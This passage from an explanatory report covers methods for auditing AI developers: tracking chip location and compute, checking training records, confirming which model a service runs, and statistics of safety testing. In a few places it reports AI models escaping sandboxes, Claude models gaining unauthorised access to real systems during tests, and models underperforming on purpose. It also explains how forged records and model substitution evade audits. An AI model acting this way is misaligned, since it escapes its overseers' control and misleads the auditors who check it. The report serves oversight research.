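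Researchers with physical access have defeated the protections on current processors. Anyone who obtains a chip's secret key can sign false statements that appear to come from that chip. Auditors therefore need seals, cameras and sampling to support a claim that nobody has opened the chips. They also need attestation, because they cannot see firmware by looking at a server and cannot be in the building every day.

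### Locating chips from a distance

The secret key can also help to show where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Since the signal has to go there and back, a reply after t milliseconds means that

distance ≤ 150t kilometres

A reply within 10 milliseconds, for example, means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Smugglers can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but they cannot make the signal travel faster than light. They could still cheat by extracting the chip's key and having another device reply from the expected place.

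Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared this method with four other categories of location check and with other ways of locating chips electronically. According to Tavenner, only physical inspections and these timed replies were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. They still recommend inspections as a follow-up. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) opposes location mechanisms, arguing that they give attackers something new to exploit.

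Technology for tracking chips' locations exists, although nobody has proved it at scale. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have demonstrated timed location checks on H100s. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to congressman Bill Foster, Nvidia, one of the association's members, had privately said that it could meet them (*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, Newsroom America, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

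Nvidia announced a related product, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips' performance across data-centre locations (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). A tool like this could help an honest company keep its register up to date, but an auditor would need evidence that the company had not edited the results.

The United States may soon legally require checks on the location of exported chips. The negotiated text of the annual defence bill, released on December 8, 2026, includes the Chip Security Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers of Congress still have to vote on the bill.

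The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the government up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. "Periodic on-site audits" are one acceptable mechanism. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that this wording does not require surprise visits. The requirement also covers only chips in foreign countries, so it would not help an auditor count the chips in a developer's American data centres.

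### Comparing activity records with declared work

Power meters, network logs and utilisation records (which show how busy each chip was) give clues about what a data centre has been doing. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for long periods and has them exchange a lot of data, whereas work for customers tends to rise and fall with demand.

Software can learn to recognise AI training from measurements such as power consumption, network traffic and memory use. Ansari reports that classifiers have done this with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, in cooperative settings where nobody was trying to disguise the work. Researchers have not systematically tested the classifiers against deliberate evasion, and their accuracy falls when a company spreads training over several cloud providers.

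A classifier that identifies training jobs with 95 percent accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company says that 10,000 jobs are not training, but 100 of them are. If the classifier is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of job, it will flag 95 of the training jobs and 495 of the others. Only about one alarm in six will be correct. The classifier would still help the auditor choose which jobs to examine, but an alarm would not prove that the company had cheated.

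Power readings alone are weaker evidence, because weather simulations and other scientific work can look similar to AI training. According to Ansari, no published study measures how often power-based detection gives false alarms. Network traffic contains more detail, but there is too much to store. A link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds, so monitoring devices would have to record random samples or analyse the data immediately.

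Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the network instead. For example, a company could connect 128 chips to each other at high speed but give the group only a very slow connection to the outside. That connection could carry text replies to users but not the updates that chips exchange in a large distributed training run. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing the company's code.

### Compute accounting

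Compute accounting means keeping and checking records of how a company used its computing power, to detect undeclared work. The auditor works out how much computing was available, subtracts everything the company can account for, and asks whether the rest would be enough to break the rule.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and the auditor examines a 30-day month. The numbers here are invented.

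| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (10,000 chips × 720 hours) | 7,200,000 |
| Declared training | 4,000,000 |
| Declared customer use | 2,500,000 |
| Idle time and repairs | 500,000 |
| Unexplained | 200,000 |

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the unexplained time is enough for

200,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 2.9 × 10^23 operations

This is about 3 percent of 10^25 operations, the amount of training above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The company would need to hide the same amount every month for almost three years to reach the threshold.

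The declared entries may be a bigger problem than the unexplained one. If the declared training needed only 3 million chip-hours, the company could hide another million inside that entry, five times the unexplained amount. Re-running parts of the declared training can help show whether the company described it truthfully. The auditor also has to judge how much computing an efficient team would have needed. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for declared jobs that seem unnecessarily slow or use more power than they should.

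Power readings can provide an independent estimate of the total work. If P(t) is the chips' power consumption and e(t) is the number of operations they perform per unit of energy, then

total operations = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

However, e(t) depends on the type of work, the chip's speed and its temperature. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the rate of work varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. In the example above, a 2 percent error would amount to 144,000 chip-hours, which is most of the unexplained remainder. Baker and colleagues conclude that measurements from outside the chip suit rules under which a small undeclared share would matter little.

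Accounting also fails if the auditor sees only some of the records. BLOOM, an open language model, took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train. Ansari cites an analysis showing that someone could in theory disguise such a run as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations. If those jobs were with different cloud providers, each provider's records might be consistent, and only an auditor who could combine them would notice the full run.

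An undeclared data centre is even harder to find. Satellite and infrared images may reveal one, but a determined company could build underground or disguise the building. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblowers and interviews to help, because large AI projects involve many people. Meta credited 529 contributors to Llama 3, for example. These sources may become less useful as AI does more of the work.

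### Which methods are ready

Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling AI hardware. Some have several readiness ratings because a simple version is ready before a secure one.

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records; workload classification in cooperative settings; rough power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; cutting off cloud customers; export controls; licences based on companies' own reports; monitoring chip factories and restricting chipmaking equipment |
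| Near-term, needing engineering but no basic research | Workload classification that resists evasion; power monitoring that can identify AI work; identity checks on cloud customers; chip registers; software-based location checks; attestation using existing commercial features; external limits on cluster size; full controls on chip production |
| Needs research and development | On-chip meters; tamper-resistant location hardware; attestation of workloads on AI chips; attestation that withstands a hostile government; cryptographic proof of training; separate guarantee processors; off-switches in chips; remote disabling; licences enforced by hardware |
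| Speculative | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties; limits on networking built into chips; political acceptance of remote disabling |

"Deployable" here means that a working version exists, even if it would not stop a determined cheat. The mechanisms in the top row mostly produce records or depend on someone granting access. Most of the mechanisms that could show directly what a chip had computed are in the third row.

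On-chip meters would count a chip's operations directly, so auditors would no longer have to infer the number from power readings. The H100 already has performance counters, but its designers meant them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for a meter but the most vulnerable to cheating.

Another design would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each deducting the work done from a fixed allowance. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or half a percent of an H100's total. Ansari doubts that this leaves enough room for protection against physical attacks. A third option is a separate guarantee processor, housed in a sealed enclosure, that would monitor all data entering and leaving the AI chip. It would be easier to protect, but security would depend entirely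 on that one component, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

None of these meters has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Even if development began now, the meters would not be widespread before 2032.

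## Checking how a model was trained and which model is running

Chips cannot yet report what they have computed, so an auditor has to start from the developer's account of how it trained a model and which model it now serves. A certificate depends on both facts. Suppose an auditor tests a model and certifies that it reveals private data in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. If the developer then serves a cheaper model under the same name, the certificate does not cover the model that customers use.

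Auditors can use a model's training history to decide which dangers to test for, so a false history can weaken their tests. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) lists facts that an auditor could learn from a true history, including the total computing power used, whether the data contained code for exploiting security flaws, and how much of the training was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. If a developer conceals that the data included a large collection of exploit code, auditors may not test thoroughly for hacking ability.

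### Committing to a training record

Training adjusts the model's weights in steps, using a small batch of data each time. Developers already save a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. A training record consists of these checkpoints, the code, the settings, and the data in the order it was used. A segment is the part of training between two consecutive checkpoints.

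An auditor can check such a record without repeating the whole training run:

1. Before training, the developer gives the auditor hashes of the data, code and settings. The hashes do not disclose the files, but they stop the developer from swapping a file unnoticed later.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and hands over a hash of each.
3. Afterwards, the auditor picks segments at random.
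4. The developer supplies the files for those segments, and the auditor checks them against the hashes.
5. The auditor starts from the first checkpoint of each segment, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The developer doesn't know in advance which segments the auditor will pick, so faking any of them risks detection. By the rule of three, if 1 percent of the segments are false, an auditor who re-runs 300 at random has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, provided that re-running a false segment always exposes it.

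The computing power needed for re-runs depends on how many segments the developer has divided the training run into. Re-running 300 segments takes 3 percent of the original computing power if the run has 10,000 segments of equal length, and 30 percent if it has 1,000. But more segments take more storage, because each one needs a checkpoint. A model with a trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, fills two terabytes per checkpoint, so 10,000 checkpoints would need 20 petabytes.

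The auditor also needs some reason to believe that the record describes what the chips actually did. Shavit proposes that each chip's firmware save a hash of the weights in its memory at random moments. The developer would then have to produce a training record that leads to those weights. Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would need to examine each year, at a company with 100,000 chips, to have a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden run within a month of its end. They would need to examine about 24,300 chips for a run the size of GPT-3's, but only 60 for a run 400 times larger, because the larger run would leave traces on many more chips.

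### Forged records

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced the method of re-running selected segments of training in *Proof-of-Learning*, but their aim was to let developers prove that they had trained a model when someone else claimed to own it. Their verifier re-runs the segments with the largest changes in the weights, rather than a random sample, because they expected a forger's shortcuts to be easiest to see there.

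Re-running a segment rarely gives exactly the same weights, because different chips round numbers differently. Jia and colleagues therefore accept a segment if the distance between the recorded weights W and the recomputed weights W′ is small enough:

distance(W, W′) ≤ δ

The auditor has to set the tolerance δ high enough for honest developers to pass, which also gives dishonest ones some room to cheat. Researchers later showed that forged records could pass the original checks. Some forgeries exploited the tolerance, and others exploited the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights or arrange the data.

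Forgery is also harder to deter in an audit than in an ownership dispute. Jia and colleagues required forgery to cost at least as much as training the model, because at that price a thief might as well train one. But Shavit points out that a developer might willingly pay double to hide a forbidden training run.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to close these gaps by preventing the developer from choosing the starting weights or the order of the data. The developer hashes every item of training data, joins the hashes with a short random number, and hashes the result. This final hash seeds a public random-number generator, which sets both the weights and the order. Changing even one character of the data changes the order completely, so a forger can't design data to suit a particular moment in training.

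They also found a cheap test that the auditor can apply to every segment. A model's loss on a piece of text measures how badly the model predicts it, and training on a text lowers the loss. Choi and colleagues define the memorisation of a text d by a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = average loss on texts kept out of training − loss on d

On average, a model's memorisation of a text peaks at the first checkpoint after it trains on that text, then fades. This peak is missing if a developer invents a checkpoint or claims training data that it never used. Run on a 1 percent sample of the data, the new tests use 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training run.

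The main experiments used GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights. Choi and colleagues simulated one developer who joined two training runs and presented them as one, and another who filled a gap with artificial checkpoints. The tests detected both. The memorisation test failed when the developer secretly added data to a segment, because an auditor cannot test for texts that the developer has not disclosed. Unusually large changes in the weights revealed the affected segments, and re-running those segments confirmed the difference.

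The method would still miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and Choi and colleagues say it cannot yet detect inserted backdoors, which is a serious gap for a certificate about hidden behaviour. The scheme for fixing the data order also does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training material during training, so nobody can hash it beforehand.

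Many models start from the weights of an earlier model instead of random numbers. Jia and colleagues require a separate proof for each ancestor, and they call the series of proofs a chain of trust. Doubts about the records add up along the chain, as they do across the premises of a safety case.

### Making the re-run match exactly

An auditor would not need a tolerance if both sides could compute identical weights, but rounding makes this difficult. Computers round after each operation, so the order of addition can change the result. A computer that keeps three significant digits would round 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice would still give 1,000. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different types of chip add numbers in different orders, and the tiny differences grow over a long training run.

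Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed most differences between chips' results by calculating with extra digits and then rounding them off, since the differences are usually confined to those digits. Occasionally, though, two chips' results fall on either side of a rounding boundary, so one rounds up and the other rounds down. The trainer therefore logs its rounding decisions near such boundaries, and the auditor copies them where needed.

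With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced identical weights, so the auditor can compare hashes instead of distances. Both sides arrange their checkpoint hashes in a tree, where each entry is a hash of the two below it, so a single hash at the top covers the whole record. If the top hashes differ, the two sides work down the tree to the first checkpoint where they disagree, which takes about 14 comparisons for 10,000 checkpoints. A judge can settle the dispute by re-running one segment of training.

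Training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as normal training, because the auditor repeats the entire run. Repeating the run would be far too expensive for a frontier model. An auditor could presumably apply exact matching to a random sample of segments instead, which would take much less compute and remove the tolerance that forgers exploited. Srivastava and colleagues tested only two small models, the larger with 117 million weights, and did not test training spread across many chips, which they left to future work and which developers use for all frontier models.

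Even an exact match shows only that the declared code and data produce the declared weights. The code or data might still be designed to mislead the auditor. Baker and colleagues list tests for such deception as an unsolved problem, and they expect that technical checks of this kind can be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress.

### Matching the certified weights

A certificate can identify a model by including a hash of its weights. To check that the developer is serving that model, the auditor needs evidence of which weights the chips have loaded. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that runs only approved code. Through attestation, the hardware can sign a hash of the weights it has loaded. If the hash is the same during testing and in service, the weights are the same. They warn that existing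 AI chips may not be secure enough to resist a well-funded government.

A model file's hash can change even when the model behaves exactly as before, for example if an engineer saves the same numbers in a different order or divides the file differently among chips. Developers often make harmless changes like these. Certificates would rarely last long if every mismatch cancelled them, but an auditor who accepted mismatches without further checks could mistake a real substitution for routine maintenance. A hash therefore works best as a quick way to confirm that nothing has changed, with another test for when it doesn't match.

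A model's behaviour can also change while the hash of its weights still matches. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had gone undetected for weeks in the software that ran its models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the bug kept the software from choosing the most likely next words, and that some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. A hash of the weights would not have revealed the bug, because it was in the software.

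### Comparing a service's replies with a reference

An auditor can check whether a service is running the certified model by comparing the service's replies with the certified model's. Replies to the same prompt vary, so the auditor has to collect a set from each and test whether both sets could have come from the same model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a simple way to do this. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For any two replies to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions where both have the same token. The auditor then takes three averages: A for pairs of replies from the reference model, B for pairs from the service, and C for pairs with one reply from each. The difference between the two sources is

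A + B − 2C

If the sources are the same, the averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. If replies from the reference model share 12 tokens on average, replies from the service share 14, and mixed pairs share only 10, the result is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. To test whether this could be chance, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and checks how often the shuffled groups differ as much.

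In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of 10 replies each. They set the test to raise false alarms at most 5 percent of the time, and it detected the typical alteration 77.4 percent of the time. The alterations included hidden marks in the text and quantisation, which means storing the weights with fewer digits to save money. The test also detected retraining on just 1,000 examples more than half the time.

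They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. With the stricter threshold they used here, chance alone should have produced fewer than one such result. Each test cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, was. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services were among those that passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.)

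A difference does not prove fraud, because the provider might have quantised the model openly or made a mistake in its software. An auditor would still have to decide, under the certification rules, whether the change is serious enough to affect a certificate.

Meta's weights are public, so anyone can produce reference replies. If a model's weights are secret, an auditor could collect reference replies from the certified copy during the audit and later compare the public service's replies with them. Gao and colleagues suggest similarly comparing a service's present and past replies to detect changes.

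*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. One service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on both mathematics and science questions. The paper cautions that passing the test does not show that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled replies.

A dishonest provider can exploit this limit in several ways. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses providers that use a substitute model for only some requests, and others that recognise benchmark questions and answer them with the genuine model. Partial substitution is hard to detect. If a provider sends a fraction q of requests to the substitute, the difference measured by Gao and colleagues' formula shrinks to q² of its full value. When one request in ten is diverted, the difference is 1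 percent of its full value, and the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many replies. At Gao and colleagues' prices, this might still cost less than $100. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates what share of requests a service diverts, in a benchmark of 16 models.

If the provider can tell the auditor from a customer, the auditor needs either requests that look like ordinary ones or a way to check replies that real customers have already received.

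### Checking individual replies

An inspector can check a past reply by giving the certified model the same prompt and comparing the replies, but rounding can again make the same model write something different. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the word it scored highest, and produced 80 different replies. One reason is that the number of other requests a server is handling can change the order of additions, and therefore the rounding.

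*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by checking the model's internal calculations. For every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest numbers in the model's last hidden layer, which holds the final intermediate results before the model chooses a token. The method uses the largest numbers because they are less sensitive to rounding than small ones. The auditor later runs the complete reply through the certified model and checks whether nearly the same numbers appear.

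In tests on three models with about 8 to 10 billion weights, Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision that they tried, with no false alarms. The method also worked across different types of chip. The record takes up 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token, so a service that generates a trillion tokens a day would have to store about 8 terabytes daily.

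Checking a reply takes less time than generating it because the auditor can process all the tokens of the finished reply at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports that TOPLOC checks run up to 100 times faster than generation, while Karvonen and colleagues put the usual gain in throughput at 3 to 5 times. *INTELLECT-2* describes a model trained by reinforcement learning with the help of computers that the organisers did not control. The organisers used TOPLOC to check randomly chosen batches of the text these computers generated, and penalised invalid ones. These checks cover part of what Choi and colleagues' method leaves out, because they help to show that the right model generated the training text, but they do not show that the later updates to the weights were correct.

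Karvonen and colleagues found two weaknesses in TOPLOC. Its single threshold for all models misses small changes, including some quantisation. The more fundamental weakness is that a matching record shows that the certified model could have processed the text, but not that it generated it. A provider could get the text from elsewhere, run it through the certified model and record the resulting numbers. That would save no money, but it would mislead an auditor checking where the text came from.

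Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of words directly. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software then adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a random-number generator, so an auditor who knows its seed can reproduce the noise and work out which token the certified model should have picked. For each token, the auditor calculates

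gap = highest total − total of the token that the provider picked

If the auditor's highest-scoring token has a total of 8.31 and the provider's token has 8.30, the gap of 0.01 is probably a rounding difference, but a gap of 3 would be suspicious. Honest providers and auditors agreed on more than 98 percent of tokens, so the gap between them is usually zero. The auditor averages the gap over many tokens and compares the average with results from honest systems.

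A variant, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal calculations, much as TOPLOC does, but needs 25 to 75 percent less data for the same accuracy. The table shows roughly how many tokens each variant needed to detect a fault almost perfectly with a false alarm rate of 1 percent or less.

| Fault | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | 300 | 2 to 4 |
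| Stored intermediate results cut to 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 | 4 to 20 |
| Wrong random seed | 100 to 500 | Cannot detect |
| Slightly too much randomness in word choice | A few thousand | Cannot detect |

These figures come from three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights. On the largest, Token-DiFR's standard score did not reliably reveal the slightly increased randomness when the honest comparison group included several hardware set-ups, but it worked when the auditor matched the provider's hardware.

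At a few dollars per million tokens, the computing needed to check 10,000 tokens costs a few cents. Some alarms will still be false, so after an alarm a sensible auditor would check a larger batch before accusing anyone.

A bigger drawback is that both variants require the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use either one on a model whose weights are secret, although an auditor working inside the company could. Token-DiFR also requires the random seed and the exact procedure for choosing words. Without these, an auditor can ask the service to reply with no randomness, but a dishonest provider could use the genuine model only for such requests. Cryptographic proofs could in principle remove the need to share the weights, but they are still far too slow for large models.

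### Models that nobody declared

All these methods test something the developer has declared, whether a training record or the model behind a named service. A developer could pass them all while secretly training a second model and using it only internally. Shavit says that publishing hashed training records would not prove that a company had trained nothing else.

Apart from a whistleblower or a leak, the way to find a second model is to account for the compute used on all the company's chips. Re-running segments of the training helps confirm the entries the company declared.

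Compute accounting works better for a model trained from scratch than for an altered copy of a declared one. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Retraining a model with 100 billion weights on 100 million tokens therefore takes about

6 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 6 × 10^19 operations

In the earlier example of a data centre with 10,000 chips, the unexplained chip-hours in one month were enough for 2.9 × 10^23 operations, almost 5,000 times as many. An auditor could rule out a secret frontier training run there without knowing whether the company had retrained its certified model for private use.

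## Testing behaviour, and how much clean results show

Once auditors know which model a company is serving, they can test how it behaves. Suppose a company sells an AI agent that fixes bugs in customers' software. It wants a certificate stating that fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks involve the agent using a password nobody gave it. The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks it can reach.

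### A test from start to finish

The auditor first defines the claim in terms of events that can be counted. The agent might open a file that contains a password, copy the password, or log in with it, and the auditor has to decide which of these count as using the password.

Next, the auditor needs scenarios. A random sample of customers' tasks would give a rate that applies to customers, but few of those tasks may put a stray password within reach. The auditor can instead create such opportunities. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this with its Siren test, which gives a model routine tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox and leaves something outside that would help the model finish.

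The auditor then fixes the settings, including the model version, system prompt, tools, time limit and any filters. The auditor should also check the test environment. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the environment connected to the open internet. A mistake like this harms outsiders. It also makes the result hard to interpret, because the model had some reason to think its targets were not real.

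Because replies vary, auditors usually run each scenario several times, but these repeats are not independent. If there are n runs in total, m runs of each scenario, and a correlation ρ between the results of two runs of the same scenario, the runs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 50 scenarios, 20 runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 runs are worth only about 95.

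To grade the runs, auditors can use a short program to search the logs for a login with the stray password. For questions a program like this cannot answer, such as whether the agent described its work honestly, they use human graders or a second AI model, called a judge.

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a low failure rate. Suppose the agent misbehaves in 30 of 30,000 runs, or 0.1 percent. A judge that catches 80 percent of real failures and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of clean runs will report 24 real failures and about 150 false ones, for an apparent failure rate of 0.58 percent, almost six times the true one. People can read the 174 flagged runs and discard the false alarms, but finding the six missed failures among almost 30,000 unflagged runs is much harder.

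Finally, the auditor needs a threshold for passing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a hypothesis test, which starts from a presumption and places the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. The choice of presumption matters most when the test is small. An auditor who presumes that the agent meets the standard has no grounds to fail it after 50 clean runs. Under the opposite presumption, the company needs about 3,000 clean runs to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

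A rule that allows no failures would reject some good systems. The table compares that rule with a larger test that allows some failures, assuming independent runs and perfect grading.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing with no failures in 3,000 runs | Chance of passing with at most 20 failures in 30,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (just too high) | 5% | 4% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 92% |
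| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | Almost 100% |

Both tests rarely pass an agent whose failure rate is at the limit. But the smaller test also rejects most agents whose failure rate is half the limit, so a company with such an agent has good reason to pay for the larger one.

The auditor should publish the threshold before the test, since anyone who has seen the results can choose a threshold that the system meets. Companies don't always do this for their own tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that its newest model had not crossed the company's second threshold for biological risk, but complained that it was unclear what score would have crossed it.

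### Failure rates and capability ceilings

The password claim is about a failure rate, so the auditor wants test conditions that represent ordinary use. A claim about a capability ceiling, such as "the model cannot run a covert propaganda campaign without human help", needs to be tested under the most favourable conditions that testers can create, because someone who steals the weights or gets past the safeguards will not use the model in the ordinary way.

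Creating those conditions is called elicitation. One obstacle is refusal, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Developers therefore test a "helpful-only" version, which has had less safety training. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was well below the level needed to run an influence operation on its own, while the finished model refused the tasks. Only the helpful-only result can support a claim about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published two months later, reports that the new model's helpful-only version was more capable than Opus 5 on its influence test.

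Testers can also retrain the model on examples of the task, write better instructions, and give it specialised software or more time to reason. They can let it make many attempts and keep the best one, or pair it with human experts who correct its mistakes.

Anthropic did the last of these when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 for biological risk. Teams used the model on two scenarios, one of them about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and experts graded their reports. According to Mowshowitz, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5.

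The low feasibility scores suggest a limit on what the model can do, but the teams also reported significant problems with the software and tools around it. Better software might have raised the scores without any change to the model's weights. An auditor would have to repeat the exercise with those problems fixed before treating 3 out of 10 as the model's limit.

A failed attempt can also be bad luck. If a model completes a task on 1 percent of attempts, it has a 61 percent chance of failing 50 times in a row. Someone who can make 500 attempts, and can recognise a success, is 99 percent likely to get at least one.

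How much a failure should change an auditor's mind depends on how often the same methods succeed when the ability is there. Say an auditor starts out thinking it equally likely that the model has a dangerous ability and that it doesn't. If the methods reveal such an ability 60 percent of the time, the probability after a failed search is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29 percent

If they reveal it 95 percent of the time, the probability drops to about 5 percent. Auditors can estimate the success rate by trying their methods on models known to have the ability. Even then, a model that underperforms on purpose could defeat methods that worked well on other models.

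### The limits of counting clean runs

Clean test runs can support a claim that a system's failure rate is low, but a low rate can still mean many failures. For example, 3,000 clean runs bound the failure rate at 0.1 percent, which still allows up to a million failures a day in a system that people use a billion times daily.

Engineers met the same problem when they began using software to control aircraft. To show that a control system fails less than once in 10^9 hours, by the rule of three, testers need 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once in 10^10 hours, so testers would wait an average of 1.14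 million years to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini argued in the same year that testing could not validate software to this level.

Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One was to fix each bug as it appeared, measure how quickly the failure rate fell and extrapolate. They fitted this trend to data from an experimental program and found that 23 bugs would have to be fixed before the program was reliable enough, and that finding the last of them would take more than 300,000 years.

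The other shortcut was to combine several separately written programs, so that one could take over when another failed. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10^10 hours. But the programs may share a weakness, and showing that they almost never fail together takes as much testing as the original problem. The same objection applies when an AI company multiplies its model's failure rate by its filter's, because an unusual request that makes the model fail may well make the filter fail too.

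Aviation regulators certify the development process as well as testing the product. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For the most critical software, independent staff verify much of this work, and the tests have to exercise the conditions behind every decision in the code. The standard does not convert this evidence into a failure rate.

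AI auditors can copy only part of this approach. They can check whether a company followed its procedures, but nobody can trace a requirement such as "do not reveal private data" to the particular weights that implement it. Checking procedures therefore gives less assurance about an AI system than about an aircraft.

Auditors can test a chatbot on a very large scale because its requests are short and separate, and thousands of copies can answer them at once. Showing that fewer than one request in a billion fails takes 3 billion clean requests, which would cost $30 million at one cent each. A service with a billion uses a day handles that many in three days. Grading the replies is harder than collecting them. A judge that wrongly flags 1 clean reply in 100,000 would raise 30,000 false alarms, and a judge that overlooks the relevant kind of failure would make a bad system look perfect. Auditors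 also have to restart the count whenever the model is updated.

### Forecasting failures that the test did not find

A test that finds no failures can still provide information about how likely they are. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this information to predict failures in deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test. Their method relies on the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a particular query produces the unwanted behaviour. A query that yields a harmless answer when tested once might yield a harmful one once in 10,000 tries.

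The auditor estimates this probability for each query in the test, either by sampling many replies or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to certain words. The second way is cheaper but needs grey-box access. Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and Jones and colleagues found that these top values grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. If p(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, then approximately

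−log p(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants. The auditor estimates them from the ten riskiest queries in the test, then calculates p(n) for a larger n.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10^−4. The tenfold increase in n shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula predicts that each further tenfold increase will also shrink it by a third.

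| Queries (n) | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | about 1 in 500 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.8 | about 1 in 60 |

A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have shown no failures, but according to the forecast, a deployment of 100,000 queries will probably include a query that elicits the unwanted behaviour about once in 60 tries.

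Small probabilities can also add up. If each query i has elicitation probability p_i, the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one reply is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

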